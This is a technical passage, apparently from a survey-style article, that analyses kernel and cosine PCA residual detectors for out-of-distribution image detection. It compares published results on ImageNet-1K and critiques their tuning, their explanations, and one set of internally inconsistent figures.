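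Both methods start from the same density estimate but change it in different ways. Lowering ν lets the SVM drop training vectors from the sum, starting with the most typical, because only vectors on or outside the boundary determine where it lies. Raising q subtracts more squared projections from the residual, so variation along the directions in which familiar data vary most counts less toward novelty.

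By symmetry, the SVM gives all four vectors on the four-point circle the same weight for every ν. At γ = 0.5 it therefore scores the centre above the training points, so no ν that accepts them can reject the centre. To reject it with the SVM, the user has to narrow the kernel, whereas with the residual the user can keep two components instead.

The SVM has one setting fewer, though. It needs only γ and ν, while the residual needs γ, q and a separate threshold. ν also determines the SVM's threshold. It is an upper limit on the share of training vectors outside the boundary, and under mild conditions that share approaches ν as the training set grows. The SVM is also less sensitive to contaminated data in one respect. Its penalty for errors grows only linearly, so moving an outlier farther out, at right angles to the separating hyperplane, leaves the hyperplane unchanged. PCA maximises variance,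 which depends on squared distances, so an outlier can have more influence the farther out it lies.

### Choosing γ and q without novel examples

Designers of novelty detectors usually have only familiar data, which can show how many familiar inputs a detector rejects but not how many novel ones it accepts. They therefore usually cannot choose settings as they would for a classifier, by trying several and keeping the one with the fewest errors on held-out labelled data. Dağıdır, Hubert and Rousseeuw (2025), in *Kernel Outlier Detection*, say that cross-validation is not applicable for this reason, and regard the one-class SVM's sensitivity to its settings as a serious weakness. Designers instead rely on rules that optimise something other than the number of errors.

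Dağıdır and colleagues set γ to 1 divided by twice the median squared distance between pairs of data points, which would give γ = 0.25 on the four-point circle. The kernel value at the median distance is then always 0.61. This avoids the extremes where all kernel values are close to 1 or all are close to 0, but the rule doesn't take into account how well the detector separates novel from familiar inputs. When there are many classes, the median also mostly reflects distances between classes. In ImageNet-1K, for example, about 99.9% of image pairs come from two different classes. The distance that separates a class from nearby novel inputs could be much smaller.

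**Explained variance.** Choosing q by explained variance fixes how well the subspace reconstructs the training data: at 90%, the average squared training residual is at most 10% of the total variance. The resulting q depends strongly on γ. For training vectors spread densely round a unit circle:

| γ | Variance explained by two components | Components needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 2 |
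| 0.5 | 78% | 4 |
| 50 | 8% | about 33 |

With an extremely narrow kernel on ImageNet-1K, the 90% rule would ask for about 1.15 million components.

The right percentage of variance to keep also depends on how the detector uses the components. Dağıdır and colleagues keep 99% to preserve enough structure for finding outliers, but their method looks for outliers by projecting the data onto many directions within the kept subspace, whereas the residual measures what lies outside it. One of their datasets has 800 regular points around a circle, 100 outliers clustered inside it and 100 near a larger circle. After the Gaussian mapping, the third component separates the three groups. Keeping that component helps their method, but a residual detector fitted to the same contaminated data would lose the information, because the residual excludes variation along kept components. Their use of 99% therefore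 doesn't justify using 99% with a residual.

One could also fit the subspace to part of the familiar data and measure the average residual on the rest. This held-out residual estimates how well the subspace generalises to new familiar inputs, and it detects a kernel that is too narrow. At γ = 5 in the first table, the training point has a squared residual of 0.25, while the unseen vector on the circle has one of 1.19. The held-out residual cannot detect a kernel that is too wide, because reducing γ towards 0 shrinks every residual, including those of novel inputs. Adding components never increases it either. Minimising it would therefore favour the widest kernel and the most components, whether or not they separate novel inputs from familiar ones.

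To avoid this, a rule needs some estimate of how much else the detector accepts. The designer could get one from artificial inputs or a separate collection of novel images, but the settings would then suit that kind of novelty. The designer could also borrow a value from a related task. When Schölkopf and colleagues looked for badly segmented or mislabelled images among handwritten digits, they used a kernel width that was common for SVM classifiers on the same dataset and so had at least proved useful there.

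### What happens on real image features

Fang and colleagues (2024, 2025) plot how FPR95 and AUROC, averaged over the novel test sets, change with kernel width and the number of components. They scale every feature vector to length one, then approximate the Gaussian kernel with either random Fourier features, which are randomly drawn cosine functions, or a Nyström approximation, which uses similarities to a small set of training points. The 2024 paper covers CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K with random Fourier features. The 2025 paper covers both approximations on ImageNet-1K, using features from a ResNet50 network.

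Intermediate values of γ work best in every case, as would be expected if neither the linear residual nor an arbitrarily truncated set of perpendicular vectors suits these features. The Nyström version is considerably more sensitive to γ than the version with random Fourier features. Fang and colleagues suggest this is because an approximation built from selected training points needs a more precisely chosen kernel, but they did not test this.

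The best explained variance differs between versions:

- about 90% for PCA on the length-one features with no Gaussian kernel, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K
- a moderate value for random Fourier features on ImageNet-1K
- over 99% for the Nyström version on ImageNet-1K

A rule such as "keep 90% of the variance" would therefore work reasonably well for the first and badly for the last. The percentages are also not directly comparable, because each is a share of the variance in a different mapped space.

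Each curve varies one setting and holds the others fixed. The curves for γ hold the explained variance fixed rather than the number of components, q. As γ increases, reaching the same percentage generally takes more components, as it does on the circle. These curves therefore show the joint effect of a narrower kernel and a larger subspace. They also don't show whether a γ that performed badly would have performed well with a different explained variance.

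### Possible tuning on the test sets

If researchers choose γ and q using results on the novel test sets, the reported performance is too optimistic, because a real user would not have those images. The 2024 paper says that its kernels were "manually selected with carefully-tuned parameters", and the 2025 paper lists the tuning as a limitation. Neither describes a separate set of novel images for choosing the settings. The instructions that Fang and colleagues published with their code explain how to extract features and run the detectors, but not how to tune the parameters.

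This doesn't prove that they tuned on the test sets. They computed the test results in the sensitivity curves for a range of settings, but they may have fixed their own settings beforehand. If they did choose from the curves, the Nyström version probably gained the most, because its performance depends most on the settings, so some caution about its lead over the other approximation is reasonable.

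An experiment in the 2025 paper provides some reassurance. Fang and colleagues learned the Gaussian kernel's parameters from the ImageNet-1K training images and their class labels, by fitting a Gaussian process (a probabilistic model defined by a kernel) to the classification task. The learning objective involved no novel images. These are the averages over the four ImageNet-1K test sets:

| Approximation | Kernel parameters | Mapped features | FPR95 | AUROC |
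|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Fourier features | set by hand | 4,096 | 48.60% | 87.53% |
| Random Fourier features | learned | 2,048 | 42.36% | 89.84% |
| Nyström | set by hand | 2,048 | 38.15% | 91.02% |
| Nyström | learned | 2,048 | 32.34% | 92.51% |

In both cases, the learned kernels lower FPR95 by about six percentage points, and the first uses half as many random features. A second method, which used the labels to select a subset of the random features, lowered FPR95 less, to 46.59%. Class labels can therefore guide the choice of kernel even though they contain no information about novel inputs. The results also suggest that the hand-set γ was not tuned very thoroughly on the test sets, since an optimal γ would have left less room for improvement. This evidence is weak, because the learned kernel may have had more adjustable parameters than a single γ. The learned kernels still need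 a value of q, which the classification task does not supply.

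## Scaling features to equal length: the cosine kernel

Fang and colleagues scale every feature vector to length one before applying the Gaussian kernel. This step alone is a form of kernel PCA, and on ImageNet-1K its improvement over the linear residual is larger than the further improvement from the Gaussian kernel.

The cosine kernel is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

k(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

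The cosine kernel k(x, y) has the feature map φ(z) = z/‖z‖, because the inner product of x/‖x‖ and y/‖y‖ equals k(x, y). The map needs no approximation and keeps the number of features at m, so the detector can use a covariance matrix instead of a kernel matrix. For a ResNet50 network on ImageNet-1K, the covariance matrix is only 2,048 by 2,048.

The detector divides each training vector by its length, then finds the mean ν of the scaled vectors and their top q eigenvectors, the columns of a matrix V. The cosine residual of a new input is

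e_cos(z) = ‖(I − V Vᵀ)(z/‖z‖ − ν)‖

Fang and colleagues call this detector CoP. They took the scaling from a nearest-neighbour detector that performs notably worse without it.

After each feature vector is divided by its length, the method is ordinary PCA. The scaled vectors lie on a sphere of radius 1, and PCA fits a flat subspace that cuts through it, so the division is the only nonlinear step. Vectors that point in the same direction get the same score, regardless of length.

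The cosine kernel therefore cannot solve the circle problem. If familiar vectors form a circle of radius 1 around the origin, scaling leaves them where they are and moves every other point of the plane onto the circle, except the centre, which has no direction. Points inside the circle then look familiar. If the cosine kernel improves detection, that is evidence that differences in length were interfering with it, but it provides little evidence about whether familiar features lie on a curved surface.

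### How length distorts the linear residual

If we ignore centring for now, doubling a feature vector doubles its residual. Suppose a familiar vector has length 30 and the part outside the subspace is 10% as long, so its residual is 3. A novel vector of length 8, with a part outside the subspace that is 30% as long, has a residual of only 2.4, so the detector ranks it as more familiar. Scaling both vectors to length one gives residuals of 0.10 and 0.30, which puts them in the right order.

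Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found this pattern in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet-1K. The linear residuals of familiar and novel images overlapped heavily on all four standard test sets. To find out why, they split the residual into two factors:

e(z) = ‖z − μ‖ · sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the centred vector and its projection onto the subspace. The angle tends to be smaller for familiar images, as one would hope, but ‖z − μ‖ tends to be larger for them, so the two effects oppose each other.

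Guan and colleagues estimate the average of ‖z − μ‖² at 393 for the familiar set, ImageNet-1K, and at 388 for Textures, 370 for iNaturalist, 335 for SUN and 334 for Places. The familiar average is the highest even though, in these estimates, they raise only the novel variances, by about 45%, to allow for skewed feature distributions.

They leave open why familiar features vary more, but one plausible reason is training. Lengthening a feature vector widens the gaps between logits and makes the softmax more confident. Training rewards this on familiar images, but nothing in it lengthens the features of images the network has never seen.

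### Linear and cosine residuals on ImageNet-1K

Fang and colleagues compared the two residuals directly on a ResNet50:

| Test set | FPR95, linear | FPR95, cosine | AUROC, linear | AUROC, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 95.46% | 67.25% | 52.01% | 83.41% |
| SUN | 97.98% | 75.53% | 44.86% | 79.93% |
| Places | 97.99% | 82.48% | 45.19% | 73.83% |
| Textures | 46.22% | 8.33% | 87.77% | 98.29% |
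| Average | 84.41% | 58.40% | 57.46% | 83.86% |

The average AUROC rises by 26 percentage points. The Gaussian kernel on top adds another 4 to 7, depending on the approximation.

On SUN and Places, the linear residual is worse than guessing because novel scenes usually have smaller residuals than familiar images, as in the example with lengths 30 and 8. Results across the test sets also roughly follow Guan and colleagues' estimates of distance from the mean. The linear residual works only on Textures, whose vectors are nearly as far from the mean as familiar ones. SUN and Places have the smallest distances and the worst results, and iNaturalist is in between on both. Four test sets are too few to establish a correlation, but we would expect this order if length were the problem.

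Textures remain easier to detect than scenes after scaling. The cosine residual still accepts most scene images, though accepting some of them is reasonable because many Places images contain ImageNet objects.

The Textures result is a bit too good. Bitterwolf and colleagues count familiar content in about a quarter of Textures images, yet the cosine residual accepts only 8.33% of the set. Allowing for sampling error, it must reject at least two-thirds of the images with familiar content, although its threshold rejects only 5% of ordinary familiar images. Presumably it reacts to the look of close-up surface patterns, whether or not a known object is present. That may well be useful, but it is not quite the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

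The comparison also covers only one trained network, and Fang and colleagues do not report how many components the linear version kept. The number of components alone is unlikely to explain an improvement this large. The best evidence on whether the improvement carries over to other networks comes from a different detector.

### The same scaling in another detector

The Mahalanobis distance is a close relative of the residual. It measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class mean, using a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share:

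d(z) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The inverse matrix divides the squared distance along each eigenvector by the variance along that eigenvector. Directions in which familiar data hardly vary therefore get the most weight. These are also the directions left in the residual after PCA removes the leading components.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, scaled the features to length one before estimating the means and the covariance, and scaled each test input's features the same way. Across 44 ImageNet networks and five test sets of novel inputs, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the networks improved. On the cleaner NINCO set alone, the average fell from 53.8% to 42.9%.

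Their explanation is that the Mahalanobis distance implicitly treats each class as Gaussian, and nearly all vectors drawn from a Gaussian in many dimensions have about the same length. In many networks, however, the lengths vary widely, both between classes and within them. In a network called SwinV2-B, long vectors got large distances and short vectors small ones, whether the image was familiar or novel, so novel images with short vectors were mistaken for familiar ones. This can happen with black or single-colour images, which activate the network only weakly. With a SwinV2 network, the unscaled distance failed on 10 of 17 such artificial image types, and the scaled distance failed on none.

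Scaling also improved the fit. For SwinV2-B, one measure of how far each class's variance departs from the shared covariance fell from 0.26 to 0.12. The method's improvement could therefore come from a better-fitting model of the training data, a score that ignores the length of the test vector, or both, and the overall comparison doesn't separate their effects.

Two of the three networks that got worse are vision transformers trained with a particular mix of augmentation and regularisation. Their feature lengths were already about as uniform as a Gaussian would predict, so scaling had little to correct, and FPR95 rose by almost three points in each. The third is a ResNet50, the architecture in Fang and colleagues' comparison, though not necessarily with the same trained weights. Its average FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%, but its FPR95 on NINCO fell from 69.9% to 61.0%. Another ResNet50,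 trained with a contrastive loss, had the largest improvement, from 95.5% to 44.5%.

These results don't test the cosine residual itself, because the Mahalanobis distance uses class labels and weights its directions differently. But they make it much less likely that the benefit of scaling is a quirk of one network. They also suggest that scaling is more likely to help when the lengths of familiar features vary widely, which can be checked without novel images.

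### Dividing after PCA instead of before

Guan and colleagues also removed length, but at a later stage. They ran ordinary centred PCA on the unscaled features and then divided the residual by the length of the feature vector:

r(z) = ‖(I − U Uᵀ)(z − μ)‖ / ‖z‖

This looks almost the same as the cosine residual. Moving the division inside shows the difference:

r(z) = ‖(I − U Uᵀ)(z/‖z‖ − μ/‖z‖)‖

The cosine residual subtracts the same mean ν from every scaled vector, whereas here the subtracted mean is μ/‖z‖, which grows as the vector gets shorter. The score therefore still depends on length. In the earlier linear example, the training mean was (5, 4) and the subspace was a rising diagonal line. Three new vectors that point in the same direction give:

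| Feature vector | Linear residual | Guan and colleagues' ratio | Cosine residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| (4, 4) | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| (8, 8) | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The ratio treats the shortest vector as by far the most novel. If novel features are short, that dependence helps.

Scaling also changes the subspace that PCA finds. PCA on unscaled features gives long vectors more weight, because variance depends on squared distances. Ignoring centring again, a vector of length 30 counts about 14 times as much as one of length 8. Scaling first gives every training image the same length, so the subspace reflects how their directions vary.

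*NECO* (2023), a related detector, measures the part of the feature vector inside the subspace. It builds on the observation that, late in training, novel features tend to become perpendicular to the subspace of familiar ones. Its score, in the form given in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), is ‖Uᵀz‖/‖z‖, the length of the projection divided by the length of the vector. Without centring, the squares of this score and the ratio r add up to 1 by Pythagoras' theorem, so the two would rank inputs identically for the same subspace. The familiar vector with 10% outside has a NECO score of 0.995, and the novel one with 30% outside has a score of 0.954.

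Guan and colleagues found that their ratio was lower on average for familiar images than for novel ones, but that the separation was weak. They did not report FPR95 or AUROC for the ratio alone, so it cannot be compared directly with the cosine residual. Fang and colleagues compared the two only after multiplying each by other scores. On ResNet50, the average FPR95 then differed by at most three points, and neither version was consistently better.

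### Is the problem length or centring?

Fang and colleagues (2025) explain the benefit of scaling differently. Novel vectors differ in length from training vectors, so their mean lies some way from the training mean, and subtracting the training mean leaves them off-centre. Fang and colleagues think this makes the novel vectors' projections misleading. Scaling brings the two means closer together, so the same centring suits both groups.

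There are reasons to doubt this. Detection requires some difference between familiar and novel inputs, and an offset between their means works if it points out of the subspace. A smaller distance between the means also proves little by itself, since dividing every vector by 30 would shrink that distance without changing the ranking of residuals.

The algebra shows when centring can matter. Write a new vector as its length L times a direction d, and let R = I − U Uᵀ be the matrix that keeps only the part outside the subspace. Then

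e(z) = ‖L·Rd − Rμ‖

The mean affects the residual only through Rμ, the part of the mean that lies outside the subspace. If Rμ is close to zero, centring has almost no effect, and the residual is approximately the vector's length times the fraction outside the subspace, as in the example with 30 and 8. If Rμ is large, even a vector of almost zero length has a large residual, so centring would help detect short novel vectors. Rμ can be computed from the training features in a few seconds, but neither Fang and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues report it.

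Some experiments would also separate the two explanations, because they predict different results:

| Change to the linear detector | If length is the problem | If centring is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fit and score without subtracting a mean | detection stays poor | detection improves |
| Keep the centring, divide the residual by length | detection improves | detection stays poor |
| Stretch novel vectors well beyond familiar length | detection keeps improving | detection gets worse again |

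Guan and colleagues' ratio amounts to the second experiment, and it modestly improved the separation. Müller and Hein did something close to the third with the Mahalanobis distance on a SwinV2 network, multiplying the novel feature vectors by a constant and leaving the familiar ones unchanged. The novel vectors were easier to detect when lengthened and harder to detect when shortened, which fits the length explanation. Nobody in this literature seems to have run the first experiment, although it would be the easiest. On the present evidence, length is the better explanation, and centring may play a small part.

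### Length as evidence of novelty

One objection to scaling is that it discards the length of each feature vector. If novel images tend to have shorter feature vectors, then a short vector is evidence of novelty that the cosine residual does not measure. Müller and Hein describe two groups that relied on this evidence by training networks on length-one features and then using the unscaled length as the novelty score.

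The linear residual grows with a vector's length, so longer vectors look more novel. This is the wrong direction for these data, so removing length improves on the linear residual even if length is informative.

A separate score can then restore the length information, so that longer vectors count as more familiar. Guan and colleagues use the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, which tends to rise with the length of the feature vector, and multiply it by 1 − r. A familiar input with r = 0.10 keeps 90% of its logit score, while a novel input with r = 0.30 keeps 70%. A short vector with much of its length outside the subspace tends to score low because both factors are small.

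The reply works only if long vectors are a sign of familiarity. Müller and Hein found that in some publicly available networks, novel features are longer than familiar ones. A designer who has only familiar data cannot tell in advance which kind of network they have, so it seems safer to remove length from the residual and to judge any score that brings it back by its own results.

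## The Gaussian kernel on normalised features

For two vectors of length one, distance depends only on the angle between them: ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2c, where c = x·y is the cosine of the angle. The Gaussian kernel then becomes

k(x, y) = exp(−2γ(1 − c))

The score of a detector that scales its feature vectors to unit length before applying this kernel does not depend on their original length, and the same is true of the cosine residual. Fang and colleagues call the cosine-Gaussian residual CoRP when they approximate the kernel with random Fourier features.

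Scaling also makes the first-order expansion accurate for every input when γ is small. Without scaling, an input can be arbitrarily far from the training data, so no fixed γ is small enough for the expansion to hold everywhere. Vectors of length one are at most 2 apart, and those from a ResNet50, whose features are never negative, are at most √2 apart. For small γ, the squared residual is then about 2γ times the squared cosine residual, so widening the kernel leads back to the cosine residual rather than the much weaker linear one.

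### What the higher powers of the cosine can fit

Expanding the exponential gives a sum over all powers of the cosine:

k(x, y) = Σ_d w_d c^d, with w_d = e^(−2γ) (2γ)^d / d! and d = 0, 1, 2, …

Each c^d is a polynomial kernel, whose feature map lists all products of d coordinates. The Gaussian kernel puts all these lists side by side and gives the products of d coordinates a share w_d of the mapped vector's squared length. The shares add up to 1. They are the probabilities of a Poisson distribution with mean 2γ, so a larger γ moves weight towards higher powers:

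| γ | Constant | First power | Second power | Third and higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 1.96% | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 7.3% | 14.7% | 76.2% |
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 99.7% |

Centring removes the constant. The first power is the cosine kernel, so everything the Gaussian kernel adds comes from the last two columns.

In the four-point circle, the second power helps detect a novel input that the cosine residual misses. The training vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), already have length one. Suppose this time that they stand for four tight classes and that a novel input points halfway between two of them, at (0.71, 0.71). All five vectors lie in the same plane, so the cosine residual with two components is 0 for each of them. But one of the coordinates that the second power adds is the product ab, which is 0 for every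 familiar vector (a, b) and 0.5 for the novel one. With three components, the cosine-Gaussian residual is 0 for the four familiar vectors, and the squared residual of the novel one is 0.0001 at γ = 0.01, 0.17 at γ = 0.5 and 1.19 at γ = 5.

In real features, an equation like ab = 0 would mean that two features never respond strongly to the same image. For example, one might respond to fur and the other to wheels. Both vary a lot across the training images, so a linear subspace is likely to include both, and an image with fur and wheels fits it well. In the space of products, the same image stands out because its fur-times-wheels coordinate is large, while that coordinate is close to 0 for all familiar images. Cubic and higher terms can express more complicated rules of this kind.

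The drawback of this flexibility is that a rule that holds for the training images may only reflect gaps in them. In the earlier example of a continuous circle, (0.71, 0.71) was a familiar input missing from the training set, so a large residual there was a false alarm. The residual would be the same if the point were novel. On ImageNet-1K the gaps are unavoidable, because a ResNet50's 2,048 features have about 2.1 million pairwise products and there are only 1.28 million training images. For almost any new image, familiar or novel, part of the vector of products will lie outside the span of the training images' vectors. Detection depends on that part being larger for novel images.

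### From nearest neighbours to a Gaussian kernel

Fang and colleagues took the scaling from the nearest-neighbour detector KNN, which scores a new input by the distance from its scaled feature vector to the nearest (or k-th nearest) scaled training vector. KNN's success suggested to them that distances between scaled vectors separate novel inputs from familiar ones, so they looked for a kernel that preserves those distances and chose the Gaussian. Their 2025 paper adds two-dimensional maps of CIFAR-10 features, drawn to preserve distances as accurately as possible, in which familiar vectors are more concentrated after scaling.

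The argument is a reasonable heuristic, but preserving distances cannot be the reason for preferring the Gaussian kernel to the cosine kernel, because the cosine kernel preserves them exactly. Its feature map is the scaling itself, so distances in its feature space are the very distances that KNN uses. The Gaussian kernel distorts them. A squared distance D between scaled vectors becomes

2(1 − exp(−γD))

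which grows like 2γD when D is small and levels off at 2 when D is large. The order of the distances survives, but large ones get squeezed together. Differences between near neighbours then count for more than differences between distant ones, and that may well be useful, though it is a different property from the one in the argument.

A second gap is that KNN uses the distance to one neighbour, while the residual is what remains of a vector after PCA removes its projections onto the leading components. We can't tell which parts of a novel vector PCA will remove just from knowing that a mapping keeps every distance. For example, the linear residual uses a feature space with exactly the original distances, but it still ranks novel scenes as more familiar than ImageNet images.

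The two detectors do meet in one limit. With a very narrow kernel and all components, the cosine-Gaussian residual ranks inputs by distance to the nearest scaled training vector, as KNN does. With a very wide kernel it ranks them like the cosine residual. Fang and colleagues' results for a ResNet50 on ImageNet-1K therefore show what lies between two known detectors. These are the FPR95 values, with random Fourier features for the third detector:

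| Test set | Cosine residual | KNN | Cosine-Gaussian residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 67.25% | 59.00% | 50.07% |
| SUN | 75.53% | 68.82% | 62.56% |
| Places | 82.48% | 76.28% | 72.76% |
| Textures | 8.33% | 11.77% | 9.02% |
| Average | 58.40% | 53.97% | 48.60% |

The average AUROC is 83.86% for the cosine residual, 85.01% for KNN and 87.53% for the cosine-Gaussian residual. An intermediate kernel beats both of its limits on three of the four sets, including iNaturalist, the cleanest, where it improves on the cosine residual by 17 points. Textures left little room for improvement. The Gaussian kernel therefore seems to contribute more than the distances it was meant to preserve. The uncertainty about how Fang and colleagues chose γ also affects this comparison, since the cosine residual has no γ to choose.

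### Gaussian, Laplacian and polynomial kernels

Fang and colleagues also tried two other kernels on the scaled features. The Laplacian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖₁), replaces squared distance with the sum of absolute differences between coordinates. The polynomial kernel is (x·y + b)^p, with an offset b and a degree p. The 2024 paper tested each with random features (a method called Tensor Sketch supplied them for the polynomial kernel), and the 2025 paper repeated the test with the Nyström approximation. All results are averages over the four ImageNet-1K test sets, for a ResNet50:

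| Kernel | FPR95, random | AUROC, random | FPR95, Nyström | AUROC, Nyström |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine-Gaussian | 48.60% | 87.53% | 38.15% | 91.02% |
| Cosine-Laplacian | 62.54% | 80.60% | 54.05% | 86.71% |
| Cosine-polynomial | 68.01% | 77.95% | 58.42% | 83.79% |
| Gaussian, unscaled | 94.88% | 50.60% | 38.15% | 35.44% |
| Laplacian, unscaled | 94.82% | 50.17% | 81.41% | 38.72% |
| Polynomial, unscaled | 96.91% | 47.22% | 86.33% | 64.65% |

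On scaled features, the Gaussian kernel performs best by a wide margin with either approximation. This result looks solid, but Fang and colleagues' explanation is harder to accept. They write that neither of the other kernels improves on the cosine kernel, and infer that sums of absolute differences and inner products "actually hurt the separability" of familiar and novel features. But their Nyström result for the Laplacian kernel, 54.05%, is more than four points better than the cosine kernel's 58.40%. The Laplacian kernel's poor result with random features may therefore come from the approximation.

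The inference about inner products fails because the inner product and the distance determine each other on vectors of length one, so they carry the same information. The polynomial kernel is a weighted sum of the same powers of the cosine as the Gaussian kernel, but stops at degree p. With offset b = p/(2γ), it converges to the Gaussian kernel as p grows, up to a constant factor that doesn't affect the ranking. At γ = 0.5, a polynomial kernel with degree 10 and offset 10 is already within 5% of the Gaussian kernel, after rescaling, for every cosine between 0 and 1. Some polynomial kernel must therefore detect novel inputs about as well as the Gaussian kernel, if both are computed accurately.

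Neither paper reports the degree and offset behind the table. With the Nyström approximation, the cosine-polynomial kernel's FPR95 is within 0.3 points of the cosine kernel's on each of the four test sets. An offset that was large compared with the degree would explain this, because the first power of the cosine would then outweigh all the higher ones. If so, the experiment hardly tested curved patterns. With Tensor Sketch, FPR95 on Textures rises from 8.33% to 59.15%. The random approximation seems to be the cause, since the same kernel scores 8.10% there with Nyström.

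The comparison with the Laplacian kernel is a bit more informative, because that kernel does not depend on angle alone. Two pairs of vectors with the same angle between them can have very different sums of absolute differences, depending on whether the vectors in each pair differ in a few coordinates or in many. The table suggests that this information is less useful than the angle. The evidence would be better if the Laplacian kernel had its own well-chosen γ. For length-one ResNet50 features, the sum of absolute differences can be as large as 64, while the squared distance never exceeds 2, so a γ that suits the Gaussian kernel can be far too large for the Laplacian kernel.

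### Does the Gaussian kernel fail without scaling?

Without scaling, the Gaussian kernel with random features is no better than guessing. On the four test sets, FPR95 is between 94.46% and 95.17%, where a random score would give 95%, and AUROC is between 50.33% and 50.83%. Fang and colleagues call this "a complete failure" and conclude that the cosine kernel is essential.

A badly chosen γ would produce exactly this. Guan and colleagues' estimate for a ResNet50 puts familiar feature vectors at an average squared distance of 393 from their mean, which means that two randomly chosen ones are at an average squared distance of 786. Scaled vectors with a cosine of 0.5 are at squared distance 1. The kernel values are:

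| γ | Scaled, squared distance 1 | Unscaled, squared distance 786 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 10⁻³⁴¹ |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 10⁻³⁴ |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0004 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.46 |

A γ that gives useful similarities between scaled vectors gives similarities of practically zero between unscaled ones. The mapped vectors are then all practically perpendicular, and the random features approximate their similarities with random errors of about 0.016 (for 4,096 features). PCA fits those errors, so the residuals don't indicate whether an input is novel. Fang and colleagues plotted the features after the Gaussian mapping and described the picture as a complete mess, as expected for mutually perpendicular vectors.

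Neither paper gives the value of γ in these experiments or mentions choosing a new one for the unscaled features. Both describe the test as the cosine-Gaussian detector with the scaling step removed, so γ probably stayed the same.

Whatever value of γ the experiment used, it must have been a poor choice. As γ approaches 0, the Gaussian residual on unscaled features approaches the linear residual, which has an AUROC of 87.77% on Textures. Apart from approximation error, a sufficiently small γ must therefore give an AUROC close to 87.77%, but the reported AUROC is 50.80%. The experiment shows that the Gaussian kernel fails on unscaled features when its width is unsuitable, but provides no evidence about how well it would do with a suitable width.

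A fairer test would at least set γ from the unscaled distances. The median rule that Dağıdır and colleagues use would give roughly 0.0006. Even then, the short feature vectors of novel scenes would probably be scored as familiar, as they are with the linear residual. Scaling is probably necessary even with a good γ, but the evidence comes from comparing linear and cosine residuals, and from KNN's worse results without scaling.

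The Nyström results for the unscaled Gaussian kernel, an FPR95 of 38.15% and an AUROC of 35.44%, cannot both be right. If a threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs and rejects 61.85% of novel ones, the familiar input has the more normal score in at least 0.95 × 61.85% = 58.8% of familiar-novel pairs, so AUROC cannot be lower than that. The values for all four test sets are inconsistent in this way. On Textures, for example, an FPR95 of 24.82% requires an AUROC of at least 71.4%, but the paper reports 42.32%.

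Tied scores are one possible cause, and kernel values that round to 0 would produce them. The Nyström mapping computes an input's features from its kernel values with the chosen training points. In 32-bit arithmetic, a kernel value at squared distance 786 rounds to exactly 0 once γ exceeds about 0.13. Inputs whose kernel values are all 0 get the same mapped vector and the same score. If most familiar inputs tie in this way, the 95% threshold falls on the tied score. A program that accepts novel inputs only when they score strictly above the threshold would then count all the tied ones as rejected, and FPR95 would be far too low.

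The reported numbers fit this account well. Suppose that a share s of familiar inputs and a share f of novel inputs score above the tie, in no particular order, and all the others are tied. The program would report f as the FPR95, and AUROC would be (1 + s − f)/2. The value of s should be the same for all four test sets, because they use the same familiar images. The reported numbers give 9.5% for iNaturalist, 8.2% for SUN, 8.9% for Places and 9.5% for Textures. Only the code that produced the table could show whether the account is correct. If it is, counting ties as accepted would raise FPR95 to 100%, and the row would be another effect of an unsuitable γ.

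### Learning the kernel from class labels

The two methods that Fang and colleagues used to learn a kernel from class labels both start from the scaled ResNet50 features.

One method keeps the random Fourier features but gives more weight to those whose values agree with the class labels. In the two-class version, with labels of +1 and −1, it scores each feature by multiplying the feature's value for each training image by that image's label, adding up the results and squaring the sum. A feature that tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other gets a high score. The method then finds the weights that maximise the weighted sum of the scores, with a limit on how far the weights can be from equal. Many weights end up at zero, so the detector can drop those features.

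Fang and colleagues extended this to 1,000 classes, using a random 10% of the training images to save memory. The method kept 1,961 of the random features. FPR95 fell by the two points mentioned earlier, and AUROC rose by 0.3 points to 87.85%. The gain is small, but this detector uses fewer features than the unweighted version. Since the unweighted version gets worse with fewer features, the benefit at equal size is probably larger.

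The other method, a deep kernel Gaussian process, adjusts the parameters of the Gaussian kernel. A Gaussian process predicts an image's class from the classes of similar images, with similarity measured by the kernel. If the kernel is too wide, images from different classes count as similar, and if it is too narrow, each training image is similar only to itself. Training maximises a quantity that rewards correct class predictions and penalises departures from the process's prior assumptions. This method produced the six-point improvements in FPR95 described earlier.

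A kernel that is good for classification may also be good for detecting novelty. One plausible reason is that classification forces the kernel's width to match the typical differences between classes, and many novel images differ from familiar ones by about as much as one class differs from another. Fang and colleagues conclude more generally that the objective matters, since a small autoencoder trained only to reconstruct familiar features had an FPR95 of 60.18%.

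They do not report the parameters that the Gaussian process learned. If it learned a single γ, the kernel is still a function of angle alone, and the whole improvement comes from better weights for the powers of the cosine. If it learned a separate width for each feature, the kernel also depends on which features differ, and some of the improvement may come from that.

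## Approximations for large datasets

PCA with the cosine kernel needs only an m-by-m covariance matrix, but exact kernel PCA with the Gaussian kernel needs the N-by-N kernel matrix. For ImageNet-1K, this matrix has 1,281,167² entries, or about 1.64 trillion, which take up 6.6 terabytes in single precision at 4 bytes per number.

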